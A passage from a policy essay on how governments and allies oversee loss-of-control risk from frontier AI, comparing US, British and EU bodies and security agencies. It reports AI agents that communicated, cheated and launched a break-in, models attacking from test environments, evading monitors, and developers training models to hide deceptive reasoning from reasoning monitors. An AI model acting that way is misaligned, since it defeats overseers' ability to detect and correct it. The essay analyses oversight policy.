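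According to LawAI, a legal research group, Germany has also established an AI Security Institute, which would begin as a virtual body. Germany took the name from Britain's institute and could also copy its research programme.

### Washington's informal power over releases

While CAISI remained an adviser, other parts of the American government began deciding who could use new models. This formally began with President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which was aimed at cybersecurity risks (Brennan Center, 2026). The order created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws. It also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to *Locked Down*, Leicht's August essay on the government's growing control over AI, the job of defining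 which models count went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could lawfully create one only under an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without either.

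The government nevertheless stopped two releases that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The White House also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, in consultation with its science and cybersecurity offices, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI at first gave the model only to a few government-vetted organisations. The company cooperated but said this should not "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

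An October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a de facto licensing system, as did Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what officials look for. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the pattern a "shadow AI policy". PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

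The government has real power here, but has not directed it at loss of control. The order's 30 days also come just before release, so they do not help with a model that a company keeps for its own research, like the main model behind the July break-in.

Officials might be able to stop a training run just by asking. OpenAI accepted a request that had no clear legal force, and Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without checking first. But a company may be more willing to give up a few weeks of sales than a training run that it expects to put it ahead. If a company refused to stop, the White House would need legal power over training, which a licence for releases would not provide.

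On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Clayton can combine American intelligence on foreign AI projects. That would help judge China's progress, which critics of the MAIM strategy consider very hard. It would do less to reveal what a model is doing inside an American laboratory, where intelligence agencies face legal limits on spying. A presidential announcement also does not create a power to halt a company's work. For the task force to be responsible for loss of control, Trump or Congress would have to give it that duty, along with examiners who could enter the laboratories.

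### Europe's regulator

The European Union has written more of this into law. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. These powers were to begin in August 2026. A code of practice published in 2025 explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply. It names loss of control as one of four risks they should assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Commission's AI Office, which has its own technical staff, supervises compliance.

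The Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, and the July incident happened at that stage. Companies that sign the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, so the AI Office should learn something about the earlier stages of models bound for Europe. It would probably not learn about a research model that a company keeps in an American data centre and never sells. The office's strongest threat is exclusion from the European market, which would not switch off a model that was already running.

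### The four-part test

| | Loss of control in its mandate? | Own staff, money and computing power? | Access during development? | Power to delay or stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pax Silica** | No | Planned fund for supply chains | No | No |
| **British AI Security Institute** | Yes, among other risks | Yes, shared with its other work | Partly, if companies agree | No |
| **CAISI** | Not a named priority | Small budget at its founding | Partly, if companies agree | No |
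| **Institutes' network** | Not a named priority | Relies on its members | No | No |
| **June order and informal licensing** | No, the order concerns cyber risks | Large agencies, but few AI specialists according to Khan | Up to 30 days before release | Can delay a release in practice, with no clear power over training |
| **Super Intelligence Force** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No power created by the announcement |
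| **European AI Office** | Yes, one of four main risks | Staff and budget, but unclear computing power | Mainly for models bound for the market | Can restrict sale in Europe, but not training abroad |

The British institute probably has the most public expertise on loss of control of any government body, but it cannot give companies orders. The White House can hold up a release, but it has used that power to address access and hacking rather than loss of control. An obvious fix would be to let an institute's findings trigger government powers. For example, Congress could require a developer to suspend internal use of a model when CAISI finds that the model has evaded monitoring. CAISI would then need the staff and computers to make such findings, and companies would need a way to appeal them.

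LawAI would begin by requiring companies to share more information. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director for American law and policy, said voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting, powers to investigate, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond. OpenAI's leaders did not recognize the significance of what their staff saw in May, so a reporting duty alone might not have helped then. An investigator with a right to see the records might have connected the warnings.

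### Should security agencies own the problem?

Governments are already moving AI oversight towards their security agencies. Whether this helps with loss of control depends on whether those agencies treat it as a separate danger or as a minor part of defending against enemies.

CNAS makes the best case that armed forces have reason to care about loss of control, since soldiers die when weapons fail. In 1991 a timing error stopped an American Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 soldiers, and in 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British and an American aircraft. Armed forces responded to such accidents by investing in testing for decades. But engineers cannot check a neural network's logic by reading through it, as they can with ordinary software, because the network learns its behaviour from data.

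Misalignment also differs from ordinary unreliability. Improving an unreliable targeting system reduces its mistakes, but if the system has learned to pursue the wrong targets, improving it may lead it to hit more of them. This problem can arise in training, without any enemy involvement, so an army that depends on such systems needs alignment research for its own purposes. CNAS expects competition to make companies underinvest in that research, and wants American research agencies, including the military's DARPA, to fill the gap. It also wants security agencies to run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would catch it.

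Security agencies also have large budgets and guarded buildings, and companies take their requests seriously. Guarded buildings matter because testing is dangerous. Leicht writes that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's test environments. Some results, such as a working method for disabling a monitor, also need to stay secret.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be defensible for a tool that sorts intelligence reports. As a general rule, though, it makes the amount of unreliability to tolerate depend on the contest with China. An agency that applied it to a frontier model still in training would rarely vote to pause.

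Military use could also make control harder. Developers usually train models to be honest and to avoid harm, but armed forces want systems that can keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help use force. CNAS warns that these behaviours might spread to situations where nobody has authorised them. War also produces the unfamiliar conditions in which hidden faults tend to appear.

Agencies without specialists could make matters worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes catch a model planning to deceive. If a procurement office rejects any model that writes down such a plan, a developer who wants the contract may train the model to stop writing it down. The office would then buy a system that is just as deceptive and harder to monitor. CNAS therefore wants the government to recruit people who know alignment research, and to keep experts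 from the companies on call for a crisis, with security clearances already in place.

Leicht is more worried about secrecy. He accepts that AI poses security risks and expects governments to take more control whatever anyone says. The government already plans to classify its decisions about which models count as frontier models. Once the important facts are secret, he argues, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to make policy, and nobody outside can check that claim.

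METR and Redwood Research investigated the July break-in and published an account of how OpenAI's agents had communicated, cheated and attacked. Other laboratories could use it to look for the same behaviour in their own models. If an intelligence agency had investigated instead, it might have classified the findings because they described a cyberattack. Researchers would then have had to wait for a similar accident somewhere else to learn about this behaviour.

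However, outside evaluators have limits too. OpenAI set the scope of the July investigation, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in October. An agency with legal powers could compel companies to cooperate. Leicht wants the law to give outsiders a role. He supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that provides for external evaluators. He also wants protection for whistleblowers and an accident investigator with the power to demand records, perhaps modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. He expects that if private evaluators become better at testing than the NSA, officials will find it harder to justify doing everything in secret.

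The evidence so far does not show that a security label by itself crowds out research on control. After adopting the label, Britain funded more of this research and published the results. But the British institute sits in a civilian technology department, inherited staff who already worked on the problem, and funds academics. The United States gave the subject little attention both before and after the change of name, which could reflect low political interest in safety as much as a preoccupation with enemies. The more useful protections are probably reserving a fixed share of the budget for loss of control and requiring agencies to publish accident reports, withholding only details whose secrecy they can justify.

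### What the allies have gained

American allies have gained some access to technology through these arrangements, but little influence over how American laboratories build it. In the founding declaration, Pax Silica's members said they would try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology. The European Commission signed on 25 June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). At the time, American export controls were preventing everyone, including Europeans, from using Anthropic's two best models.

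The leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, had met in France the week before. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Access would help banks and hospitals plan, and it might let allied experts examine a model sooner. But an ally with this access could still have no way to object if an American company resumed a dangerous training run.

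Pax Silica's structure does not encourage allies to press for more. Bean describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which the United States combines the common declaration with separate agreements with each partner. For example, Helberg, who chaired the June summit according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, highlighted a bilateral AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates there, according to The National (2026). Separate deals let Washington draw on each country's strengths, which Bean considers an advantage, but they also leave each partner to bargain alone with a much stronger one. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve real choices about technology only by acting together.

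Countries can also join China's organisation, which had grown from 29 members to 38 by August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Having a second offer gives smaller countries some bargaining power, which the draft American letter looks like an attempt to take away. These countries are more likely to use that power to get cheaper models or investment than to ask for inspections, because the benefits of a safer laboratory, unlike those of investment, go to everyone.

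Allies in the chip supply chain, such as Japan and South Korea, are better placed to bargain. Together they could offer secure supplies in return for the right to place their own examiners in American laboratories and to demand a pause when those examiners find that a model is evading control. Neither Pax Silica's founding declaration nor the June statement includes such an exchange.
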